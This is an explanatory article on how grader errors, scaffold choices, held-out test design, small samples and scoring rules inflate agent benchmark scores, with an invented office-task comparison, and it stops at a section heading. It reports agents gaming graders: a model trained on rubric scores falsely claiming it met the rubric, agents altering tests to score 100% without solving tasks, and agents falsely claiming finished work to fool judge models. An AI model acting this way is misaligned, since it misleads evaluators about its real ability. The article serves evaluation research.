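# How Grader Errors, Held-Out Test Design and Small Samples Create False Gains in Agent Benchmarks

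## What does an agent benchmark score measure?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure, usually automatic, for deciding which of them an AI agent has completed. An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a shell, a browser or a company's software. Researchers use these benchmarks to rank models and to choose between training methods. To compare two methods, a team trains one agent with each, runs both agents on the same tasks, and prefers the method whose agent passes more of them.

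An agent trained with method B can pass more tasks than one trained with method A even if method B doesn't train better agents. This can happen in three ways. The grader, which decides whether a run succeeded, may pass wrong work more often for B's agent than for A's. The test tasks may allow the same shortcuts as the training tasks. Or there may be too few tasks to tell the two agents apart. In a results table, a higher score from any of these looks the same as a real improvement.

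### From a task to a recorded score

In an imaginary office task, an agent works in a company's accounts software and receives the instruction "Enter the attached invoice from Harrow Paper as a bill, due 30 June." At the start, the supplier is on file, the invoice is for £412.50, and no such bill exists. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), whose corpus contains about 923,000 evaluation records from 30 agent benchmarks, defines a task as this pair of instruction and starting state. The evaluation harness is the code that sets up the tasks, runs the agent, calls the grader and records the score. A run begins when the harness loads the starting state and gives the agent the instruction.

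A language model only produces text. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, carries out the actions the model writes, and returns the results to it. Many papers call the scaffold the harness, but it is a different program from the evaluation harness. In the office task, the model might write a command to open the supplier list. The scaffold opens the list and returns its contents. The model then writes a command to select Harrow Paper, and they continue in this way to enter the amount and due date and click Save.

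An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, which controls, among other things, what the model sees at each step, how its output is read, when to retry and when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard figures for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. That 9.5-point gap is well above the 2 to 4 points that, according to the paper, other papers present as a meaningful advance. Krsteski and colleagues accordingly treat an agent as a model plus a scaffold, so a score measures the two together.

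A run ends when the model declares the work finished or when the scaffold cuts it off. *HyperTool* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, cuts off any run that exceeds 50 tool calls or 128,000 tokens of context (a token is a word or a piece of one). Evaluators must decide how to score runs that break off before the work is finished. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests agents on several existing benchmarks, gives a score of 0 to any run that left nothing to grade. Leaving such runs out of the average would inflate the score of an agent that often fails to finish.

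The grader can be a set of tests, a comparison of end states, or a language model acting as judge. For the Harrow Paper bill, a comparison of end states would check the accounts database for a bill with the right supplier, amount and date. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which records what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the transcript can give credit for a booking that was never made.

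Some graders return a number between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. They often use a rubric, a list of criteria that usually have weights. PaperBench, a benchmark on replicating research papers, uses a weighted rubric and, according to *AgentTime*, has no pass mark. OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark on operating a computer, gives partial credit but counts a task as complete only if the agent meets every checkpoint. Suppose a rubric for the bill gives 0.4 for the amount and 0.3 each for the supplier and date. An agent that gets only the date wrong scores 0.7. It fails if it must meet every criterion but passes if the threshold is 0.6.

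Finally, the evaluation harness adds up the verdicts. The simplest summary is the pass count, the number of tasks passed out of the number attempted. If the agent attempts each task more than once, the results can also be summarized as pass@1, the chance of passing in one attempt; pass@k, the chance of passing in at least one of k attempts; or pass^k, the chance of passing in all k. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts passes three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The same agent passes at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time. Any of these three figures could appear in a table as the agent's success rate.

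### When the verdict is wrong

A false positive is a run that the grader passes even though the agent did not do the task. If the grader for the bill checks the supplier and amount but not the date, an agent that enters the wrong date, 30 July, still passes. A false negative is a correct run that the grader fails. This happens if the software stores the amount as 412.5 and the grader searches for the text "412.50".

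Two rates describe a grader. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of truly failed runs that it passes. The sensitivity, s, is the share of truly successful runs that it passes. If 40 of 100 runs truly succeed, and a grader passes 36 of those 40 and 12 of the 60 failures, then s is 0.9, f is 0.2, and the benchmark records 48 passes instead of 40. Of the 48 passes, 12 are wrong, so the false share of passes is 25%. Papers sometimes call this share the false-positive rate too, but it depends on the agent as well as the grader. With the same grader, an agent that truly succeeds in 80 of 100 runs gets 76 passes, of which only 4, about 5%, are wrong.

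An easy way to look for false positives is to score an agent that takes no useful action. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for judging whether a task requires the ability in question and whether the grader's verdict matches success. It also reports the results of running a do-nothing agent on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent returned empty responses and passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of its time, had passed 35%. The benchmark includes requests that are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an empty response to these counted as a success.

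A heuristic baseline is a simple hand-written rule or script, with no training, that runs on the same tasks under the same grader. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report results from their own ComtradeBench, in which an agent must fetch and clean trade records from an unreliable data service. Two frontier models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold was doing the hard parts (retrying, removing duplicates, submitting), and the grader never compared the submitted records with the true ones, so invented records got the same score as correct ones. After the team gave those decisions back to the model and graded against the true records, eight models that had looked alike ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

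### When a higher score means a better agent

The ComtradeBench team draws three requirements from this case for a score to be evidence about a model: the model makes the decisions that matter, the grade depends on whether the work is correct, and the report shows how scores vary between runs. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists three statistical conditions that it says language-model researchers already know well: the test items represent the population of interest, the test set is independent of the test-takers, and the test set is large enough. A comparison of training methods needs both a grade that depends on correctness and an independent test set, but each list includes only one of them.

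Attributing a higher score to training requires everything else to stay the same. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers hold the operating system image, application versions and scaffold constant, and disclose them, before comparing scores. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) adds tool permissions, time limits and scoring logic to the list. She also describes one of her own planned experiments that did not meet this requirement. One arm altered the code repository before the agent saw it, so the two arms had different tasks under the same names.

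With that much in place, "B scored higher than A" supports "B trains better agents" only if three further things are true.

The grader must have the same f and the same s for both agents. As long as it passes true successes more often than failures, equal error rates shrink the expected gap between two agents but cannot reverse it. Unequal error rates can create a gap between agents that succeed equally often. The agent in the earlier example had 40 true successes in 100 runs and 48 recorded passes. If a second agent has the same 40 true successes and the same s, but its failures look more convincing and raise f to 0.35, it records 57 passes.

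During training, an agent can learn to earn the score through a flaw in the grader or the evaluation harness instead of by doing the task. This is grader exploitation, which many papers call reward hacking. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained on a judge's rubric scores. As training went on, the model increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for, and the judge could award such responses high scores.

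The tasks must also test what the researchers claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) calls this construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure. If researchers claim that an agent has become better at office work, its success on bills from Harrow Paper after training on bills from forty other suppliers is weak evidence. The agent may have learned bookkeeping, or it may have learned the benchmark's protocol, the way the benchmark presents its tasks (such as file layout, tool names and message formats). Benchmark designers therefore set aside held-out tiers, groups of tasks that they keep out of training and define by how much they differ from the training tasks.

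An agent may need to learn very little to raise its benchmark score. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) audits methods that improve agents by rewriting their instructions. The auditors searched the improved instructions for the line most likely to explain the gain, wrote it as a single rule and added it to the original agent. Where the benchmark had a shortcut, that rule alone was enough to produce the gain. Because they chose the rule after reading the instructions, the test does not show that the rest of the instructions were worthless. They also found no shortcut on four benchmarks.

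The difference between two scores must also be larger than chance would explain. Language models vary from run to run, and any set of tasks is a sample. Jarmak reports that one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks, mostly because of a single task. When she ran everything three more times, the lead fell to 0.0035, and the two configurations scored the same on that task. Larger sets do not remove the problem. Jarmak cites a measurement by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, over 60,000 runs on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in which the single-run success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Small benchmarks are also common. In the *Messier* corpus, ten of the 30 benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks. Yet when Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, mostly from before agents became the main concern, only 16.0% used uncertainty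 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

When two systems attempt the same tasks, only the discordant tasks, those that one system passes and the other fails, provide evidence about which system is better.

### An invented comparison of two training methods

Supervised fine-tuning, one of the two usual methods, continues a model's training on recorded runs that serve as good examples, making the model more likely to write what the example contains at each step. *HyperTool*, for instance, verifies the runs first and then trains only on the text that the model itself must produce, leaving out the results that the tools return. *SENTINEL* (2026) credits the method with teaching tool-call formats, task procedures and common patterns of execution.

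In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the training tasks itself, and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Fine-tuning can also use a grader to choose which runs to keep, but *Phantom Gains* (2026) points out that this filter only discards failed attempts, whereas reinforcement learning makes the model less likely to repeat them.

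*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the two in sequence on held-out test sets from three collections of tool-calling data. The comparison below is a simpler example with invented numbers.

A team trains the same language model in two separate ways on office tasks like the Harrow Paper task. Method A is supervised fine-tuning on recorded runs. Method B is reinforcement learning, where the benchmark's own grader supplies the reward. As a heuristic baseline, the team also writes a script, H, that copies each labelled value in the attached document into the form field with the most similar name, then saves.

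The benchmark has 60 tasks in three tiers of 20, and none of the tasks were used in training. The first tier has new instances of the training templates. For example, one template is "Enter the attached invoice from this supplier as a bill, due on this date", and a new instance changes the supplier, amount and date. The second tier has new templates in the same software, such as matching a payment to a bill. The third tier uses an application that does not appear in training. Both agents use the same scaffold and limits. A, B and H each attempt every task once, and the same grader judges every attempt.

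| Reported passes | New instances (20) | New templates (20) | New application (20) | All tasks (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script H | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 (30.0%) |
| Method A, supervised fine-tuning | 13 | 8 | 5 | 26 (43.3%) |
| Method B, reinforcement learning | 17 | 10 | 5 | 32 (53.3%) |

The table counts passes reported by the grader, which may differ from the number of tasks the agents completed. The counts are consistent with anywhere from 6 to 38 discordant tasks, meaning tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. B passes 6 more of the 60 tasks than A, a difference of 10 percentage points, and a paper with these results would very likely present them as an advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning.

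## How does a grader come to pass work that is wrong?

A grader passes wrong work when it checks for a sign of success that an agent can produce without succeeding. In the invented comparison of methods A and B, the script H matches values to fields by name, so it might copy the invoice date into "Due date" on the Harrow Paper bill. If the grader doesn't check the due date, that bill could still be one of H's 18 passes.

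The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, defines two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the targeted ability. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. The paper surveyed 17 agent benchmarks, most of which leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025, and assessed ten in detail. Seven of the ten violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

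One missed item on the checklist was enough to count as a violation. For example, MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, violated task validity only because its instructions leave out the versions of important software. The violation counts are therefore a poor guide to how far scores are inflated. The team ran separate experiments on individual benchmarks to measure that.

### Tests that check too little

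Tests cover only some of the ways work can be wrong. KernelBench is a benchmark for writing GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Its grader runs each kernel and a reference program on random inputs and compares the outputs. The numbers in the inputs vary, but their shape and memory layout don't, so a kernel that fails on any other shape can still pass. In some tasks, the correct output is also the same whatever the numbers are. One task is to compute the mean of a softmax, a function that turns a list of n numbers into positive values that add up to 1. The mean is always 1/n, so a kernel that ignores its input and returns that constant gives the right answer.

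Zhu and colleagues had a language model propose extra tests, checked them by hand, and ran them on kernels that another research group had generated. The original grader had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. This figure comes from one system's output, and another agent's kernels might fail the extra tests more or less often.

Careful test-writing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the graders of six benchmarks by running them on solutions of known quality. It describes the hand-written tests of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, as the strongest of the six. The team removed one block of changed lines at a time from each DeepSWE task's reference solution and graded what was left. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. Removing single lines instead raised the count to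 50, but the team discounts that figure because many of those lines were comments or documentation.

The same team found larger gaps in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate grading program for each task. In one task, the agent processes a file of transactions. The grader compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to a result that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

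Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, tried a simpler version of this experiment at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations. They took the finished documents for 38 office tasks and corrupted the most important number in each. None of the 38 grading programs failed its corrupted document. In 25 cases the score stayed at 1.0, and in the other 13 it fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%. Coding models had written these programs, and all of them had passed the usual check, which is to give the reference answer full marks. That check can catch a grader that is too strict, but not one that passes everything.

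A grader can also verify every requested change and miss an extra one. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) added an unrequested change to correct runs. One task in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, is to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The grader uses the recipient to match each new request to an expected share but doesn't count the requests, so a run that bills one coworker twice passes. Across 48 AppWorld tasks, repeating the last action produced six confirmed false positives, all from two task templates. In WorkArena, a benchmark on business software, when the grader ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra form field. The Harrow Paper grader would likewise pass an agent that saved the bill twice if it checked only whether a matching bill exists.

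Abrich designed these edits after reading the graders' code, so the counts show that the loopholes exist but not how often agents trigger them. Duplicate actions do happen, though, and 29 failed runs in AppWorld's own baselines issued the same payment request twice. The repair needed only one added count per template, which rejected all six duplicates and still passed every correct run.

Sometimes a grader passes wrong work because it checks for evidence that can appear even when the task wasn't done. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. For one type of attack, its grader searched the database log for a particular command, which could appear there without having run. Zhu and colleagues corrected this error, which they estimate had inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

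### End states that are correct before the agent acts

A grader that compares end states will pass an agent that does nothing if the task calls for no change to the database. The do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks this way, because those tasks contain requests that an agent should refuse. Zhu and colleagues report that it also passed 6% of the retail tasks.

The task was to look up the ticket, apply the fare rules and tell the customer that the ticket is non-refundable. An agent that returns an empty message has done none of this, so its pass is a false positive even if an unchanged database is the right result.

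Whether an omission matters depends on what the task asks for. In nine of Abrich's WorkArena runs, the agent skipped a requested field and passed because the default value was already correct. He counts these omissions as harmless because the task was to produce a certain record and the saved record was right.

τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, still has the flaw. Zhang and colleagues tested 146 of its airline and banking tasks. In 24 airline tasks the reference solution changes nothing in the database, and in 23 of these the grader has no other check, so an agent that does nothing passes. They also tried near-misses, which are reference solutions with one step removed or one value slightly altered. On 33 further tasks the grader rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it rejected only 53% of the near-misses.

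### Answers that contain everything

Some graders search the agent's message for an expected piece of text. If the question is how much the company owes Harrow Paper, a grader might look for "412.50". An agent will then pass if it pastes the entire ledger into its reply or lists every amount it can find. Negation causes a similar error, because a grader that looks for "refundable" will also find it in "not refundable".

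In τ-bench, 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks have this weakness. An agent that prints the whole database scores 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. An agent that does nothing already scores 38% on the airline tasks, so printing the database adds only 2 points there.

Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in WebArena, where agents operate copies of real websites. The matching ignores anything around the expected text. This flaw and an unreliable judge model together inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. That is small compared with the KernelBench figure, but as large as many of the differences papers report between agents.

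### Judge models that accept the agent's account

A judge model can grade answers that no string comparison could handle, but it can also pass wrong ones. One WebArena task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The judge passed an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, although the expected answer is 63 minutes.

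What the judge receives limits which errors it can detect. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. Some faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that received only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the original, correct runs equally often because its input was identical in both cases, so the flags did not show that it had detected the faults. When Mohammadi instructed the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 correct runs.

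Real failures are harder to detect than inserted ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could distinguish true successes on τ²-bench from false ones, where the agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't. Judges were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspect than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 under any of the prompts tested, even with the full task specification.

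The judges did worse when they compared false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it hadn't finished. Both kinds of run are failures, but the judges rated the honest ones as more likely to have failed. A training method that teaches an agent to sound as if it has finished could therefore raise the agent's score from such a judge without helping it complete more tasks. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this more directly and reports that rewriting only the agent's written reasoning, and not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90% across 800 web runs.

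Evaluators sometimes cite a judge's agreement with another grader as evidence that the judge is reliable, but such agreement can mislead. In *TeamBench* (2026), three judge models labelled 285 runs as pass or fail. Their agreement with one another (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.74 when they could see the verdict of the benchmark's own grader, and 0.07 when they could not. With the verdict hidden, one judge, Gemini-3 Flash, passed 53% of the runs, while the benchmark's grader passed 14%.

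A judge can also apply a tolerance inconsistently, accepting some answers outside it and rejecting others within it. MCP-Atlas uses one judge model for all of its 500 tasks and allows numerical answers to be off by up to 5%. When Zhang and colleagues tested the judge, it accepted values that were 6% off on 40 tasks and rejected values that were 4% off on 100 tasks. When they submitted the same input twice, the verdict changed on 72 tasks.

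### Graders that rely on material the agent can change

The last kind of false positive occurs when the agent can modify the tests, the expected answers or the program that reports the result. It can then change the verdict without doing the task. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, kept its tests where the agent could access them, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without solving any of the tasks.

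Other benchmarks have had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench (a benchmark of command-line tasks) without solving any tasks. All three graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and accepted the output. The remedy is to grade in a separate environment. Better tests would not have helped, because the agent could interfere with any test that ran in the environment it could modify.

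The 31-point estimate for KernelBench concerns kernels that a system had produced, whereas the 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get if it exploited the flaw on every task. The SWE-Lancer figure doesn't show that any published score was inflated. Zhu and colleagues caution that their findings describe the benchmarks at the time of writing and may not apply to later versions.

### Tests that reject correct work

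Many well-known audits of graders mainly found false negatives, which lower an agent's score. Finding false negatives in a benchmark is not evidence that its grader also passes wrong work.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these because its model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

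- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demand details that the description leaves open. In one, they import a function under a name that the description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

Both of the main faults make tests reject correct work, which was a likely result of how the audit selected tasks. It included only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so it would have left out a task whose tests accepted almost anything. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark, and the audit did not examine 362 of the 500. The 16.4% is still more than the 5% to 10% once estimated by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

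A pass on strict tests can still be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning recalled that parameter from the software's release history. The solution worked, so this was not a false positive, but the pass depended partly on information about the original fix that an equally capable model might lack.

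OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice after conducting a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents under human supervision confirmed 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers, five to a task, confirmed 249 (34.1%) in a separate review. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

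This audit counted tests that accept incomplete work as a separate category. The agent-assisted review identified this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks (about 30), and the engineers did so in 9.4% (about 69). Quoting the 30% as the share of tasks with inflated results would overstate the problem several times over. The true share of lenient tasks could still be above 9.4%, because the filter relied partly on traces of failed attempts, and a task that wrongly passes every attempt leaves no such traces.

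OpenAI reports that the best models now pass 80.3% of these tasks. If about 30% are broken, only 70% are sound, so broken tasks that the models pass must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these passes may come from weak tests. In others, the models may have guessed or remembered what the task description left out.

An audit's findings depend heavily on which verdicts the auditors examine. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* covers 150 failed runs on five benchmarks, of which 15.3% should not have counted as failures. Since the auditors looked only at failures, they could not have found a false positive. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects in its own graders, of which 24 were false negatives and only two were false positives. One of the two was severe. The grader for a fluid-dynamics task gave full marks to a 134-line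 program that only evaluated formulas printed in the instructions and simulated nothing.

Auditors who start from wrong solutions get the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the grading programs of Agents' Last Exam for flaws, then had a second model try to refute its findings. Of the 158 reported flaws that the second model did not refute, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. None of these audits yields an f or an s for a particular agent. To learn what share of an agent's passes are wrong, someone has to check its passing runs by other means.

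### Would a maintainer accept the work?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, has twice compared automated tests with human review. In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its success rate on tests written by the projects' maintainers was 38%, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) and judged that none could be merged into the projects without further work.

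Of the 15 pull requests, four had passed the tests, and only one of those four got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but these flaws can make a pull request unmergeable without making it wrong. By the definition of a false positive used here, the rate is one in four, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

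METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study with a better answer to this objection. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that 68% as the ceiling and scaled the agents' results to it. After this adjustment, the agents' success rate was still 24.2 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

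The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and these are false positives in the strict sense. Others worked but were badly written. Newer models did not improve evenly on correctness and code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes in which the core function was wrong, possibly only because more changes passed. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of tasks on which the maintainers also accepted its work barely rose. Much of its progress was on tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests and the maintainers objected to Claude Opus 4's change only for poor code quality.

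Given this objection, the rejection rate is still useful, but only as a rough upper limit on the share of passes that are false. The limit is loose because maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human changes. The true share could also be higher than the limit, since the maintainers could not run tests and may have missed bugs. METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on ability, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback and better instructions might fix many of the quality problems.

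The right standard for passing depends on what the researchers claim. Functional tests can support a claim that an agent fixes bugs, but a claim that its work is ready to use needs something closer to a maintainer's review. The team in the invented comparison faces the same choice, because a Harrow Paper bill with the right supplier, amount and date might have an empty description field that an accountant would want filled in. If the team decides whether such a bill passes only after seeing that B has 32 passes and A has 26, it can choose the definition of success that favors the method it prefers.

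## How can the scoring rule or the evaluation harness decide which method wins?

Even when every check in a grader is correct, the evaluators must decide how to combine the checks into a score, and that decision can change which agent wins. Suppose the grader for the Harrow Paper bill has four criteria: the right supplier, the right amount, the right due date, and no change to any other record. Say two agents, P and Q, each attempt ten tasks graded this way. P meets all four criteria on five tasks. It gives up on the other five without saving anything, so it meets only the last criterion on those. Q meets all four on three tasks and gets only the due date wrong on the other seven.

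Under all-criteria-met scoring, a run passes only if it meets every criterion, so P passes 50% of its tasks and Q passes 30%. The mean share of criteria met is the average, over all runs, of the fraction of criteria each run meets. P's five complete runs count 1 each and its five abandoned runs count 0.25 each, for a mean of 62.5%. Q's mean is 82.5%. Switching from the first scoring rule to the second therefore turns P's 20-point lead into a 20-point deficit.

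Other rules fall in between. A threshold passes any run that meets a minimum share of the criteria. A weighted bonus gives partial credit, plus extra credit for meeting every criterion. Mehta and Chen (2026) use such a bonus as a reward in reinforcement learning in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. A run scores (c + w·a)/(1 + w), where c is the share of criteria met, a is 1 if the run meets all of them and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of the bonus. They set w to 0.5, so a run that meets three of four criteria scores 0.5, and meeting the fourth raises the score to 1.

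| Scoring rule | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| All four criteria met | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Mean share of criteria met | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| At least three criteria met | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Share plus bonus, w = 0.5 | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| Share plus bonus, w = 2 | 54.2% | 47.5% |

With the bonus, P and Q tie when w is exactly 1. Q wins below that and P wins above it.

The right rule depends on what happens to the work afterwards. If a bookkeeper reviews every bill, Q leaves one field to correct and P leaves half the bills to enter from scratch. If nobody reviews them, Q's seven wrong due dates go straight into the payment schedule. The mean share also has the weakness that a do-nothing agent scores 25%, because it changes no other record, so 12.5 of P's 62.5 points come from runs in which P saved nothing.

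Thresholds have a different weakness, because a small change in a run can move its score across the line. Agents' Last Exam sorts its scores into pass, partial and fail. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent configurations on 108 of its tasks, five times each. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of tasks fell into more than one of these categories across the five runs.

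Changing the scoring rule doesn't always change which method wins. Mehta and Chen, who work at the data company Surge AI, trained separate copies of one model on different datasets and tested two of them on AutomationBench, a benchmark of office work across business applications. The copy trained on tool use gained 12.7 points over the original model in pass rate, which requires every check to succeed, while the copy trained on documents gained 8.0. The tool-use copy also gained more in the share of required checks met, 20.6 points compared with 15.4.

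On a third measure, which falls to zero if the agent breaks any of the task's rules, the copy trained on tool use gained 17.6 and the copy trained on documents gained 7.8. The tool-use copy leads on all three measures, but its lead is about twice as large on this one as on the other two. This is because training on documents raised the share of tasks with a broken rule from 34.7% to 40.0%, while training on tool use lowered it from 37.3% to 32.5%.

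### Pass or fail against graded credit

When a task produces a quantity, such as a running time or a contest score, a pass/fail grader discards most of that information. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, measured the effect by scoring the same released runs in several ways. Their clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimization contests unrelated to Agents' Last Exam. They sorted the top ten of its 145 models into tiers, starting a new tier only when a model was significantly worse than the leader of the current tier.

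Scoring by contest performance separates the top ten models into three tiers, while scoring the same runs pass/fail against the median human contestant puts them all in one. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, and five models do so on 39 of the 40 problems, so those five get the same pass/fail score however far above the median they are. With only 40 tasks, the team is confident of only two tiers under contest scoring, which is still one more than pass/fail scoring produces.

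The cap at the human reference causes the loss. When the team gave partial credit below the reference but no extra credit for exceeding it, the top ten still formed a single tier. When it gave no partial credit below the reference but credited the margin above it, all three tiers came back.

The team proposes a ratio-based score to credit that margin. If J is the measured quantity, J_base a weak baseline and J_ref the reference, a valid run scores log(J/J_base) divided by log(J_ref/J_base), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. Suppose the task is to speed up a program, the baseline is the program's original speed, and the reference is an expert's version that runs twice as fast. Speedups of 2x, 4x and 8x then score 1, 2 and 3. A pass/fail grader would pass all three without distinguishing between them.

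The team derives the logarithm from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, and successive improvements should add up. The maximum of 3 is a convention that stops one task from dominating the average.

A single scoring threshold can separate only models whose ability is near it, so moving the threshold changes which models it separates. When a benchmark no longer separates the best models, the usual response is to make it harder. On ALE-Bench, raising the threshold from the median human to the contest winner split the top ten newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the models released before 2026 then scored zero on every problem.

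Some Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests discard similar information. In one task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test measures how long the new query takes but reports only whether that time meets a threshold. The team counted 18 such tasks among the benchmark's 89. They re-ran 13 of them with four models, three times each, changing the tests only to print the measured quantity. On a portfolio-optimization task, three of the models passed every run, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. Across all 13 tasks, the printed quantities improved the ranking only slightly, separating four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass/fail.

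Graded credit did not help everywhere:

- On MLE-bench, grading by medals already separates the top ten into four tiers. The graded score produces three, because a few extreme values in the underlying competition metrics add noise.
- On METR's software tasks, only 3.7% of runs beat the human reference, so there is little margin to credit.
- SWE-fficiency, a benchmark on making code faster, already has a graded score, but that score puts its seven models in one tier. Pass/fail against the expert's speedup, on a slightly smaller set of tasks, gives four.

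SWE-fficiency's official score is a harmonic mean, so very low values dominate it. Speedups of 4, 4 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 2.7 but a harmonic mean of about 0.29, so the score mostly reflects a model's worst results. A graded score can therefore rank models worse than a pass/fail score if it is averaged poorly.

Many tasks also have no quantity to recover. In samples of 20 to 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench, Dong and colleagues found none that compared a quantity with a threshold. The Harrow Paper bill is like these, since it is either correct or not.

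Agents also differ in cost, but the team advises against combining cost and quality in one score. When it did so on ALE-Bench, 129 of 137 pairs of neighbouring models changed places as the exchange rate between quality and cost moved from 0.5 to 2.

### Runs that never reach the grader

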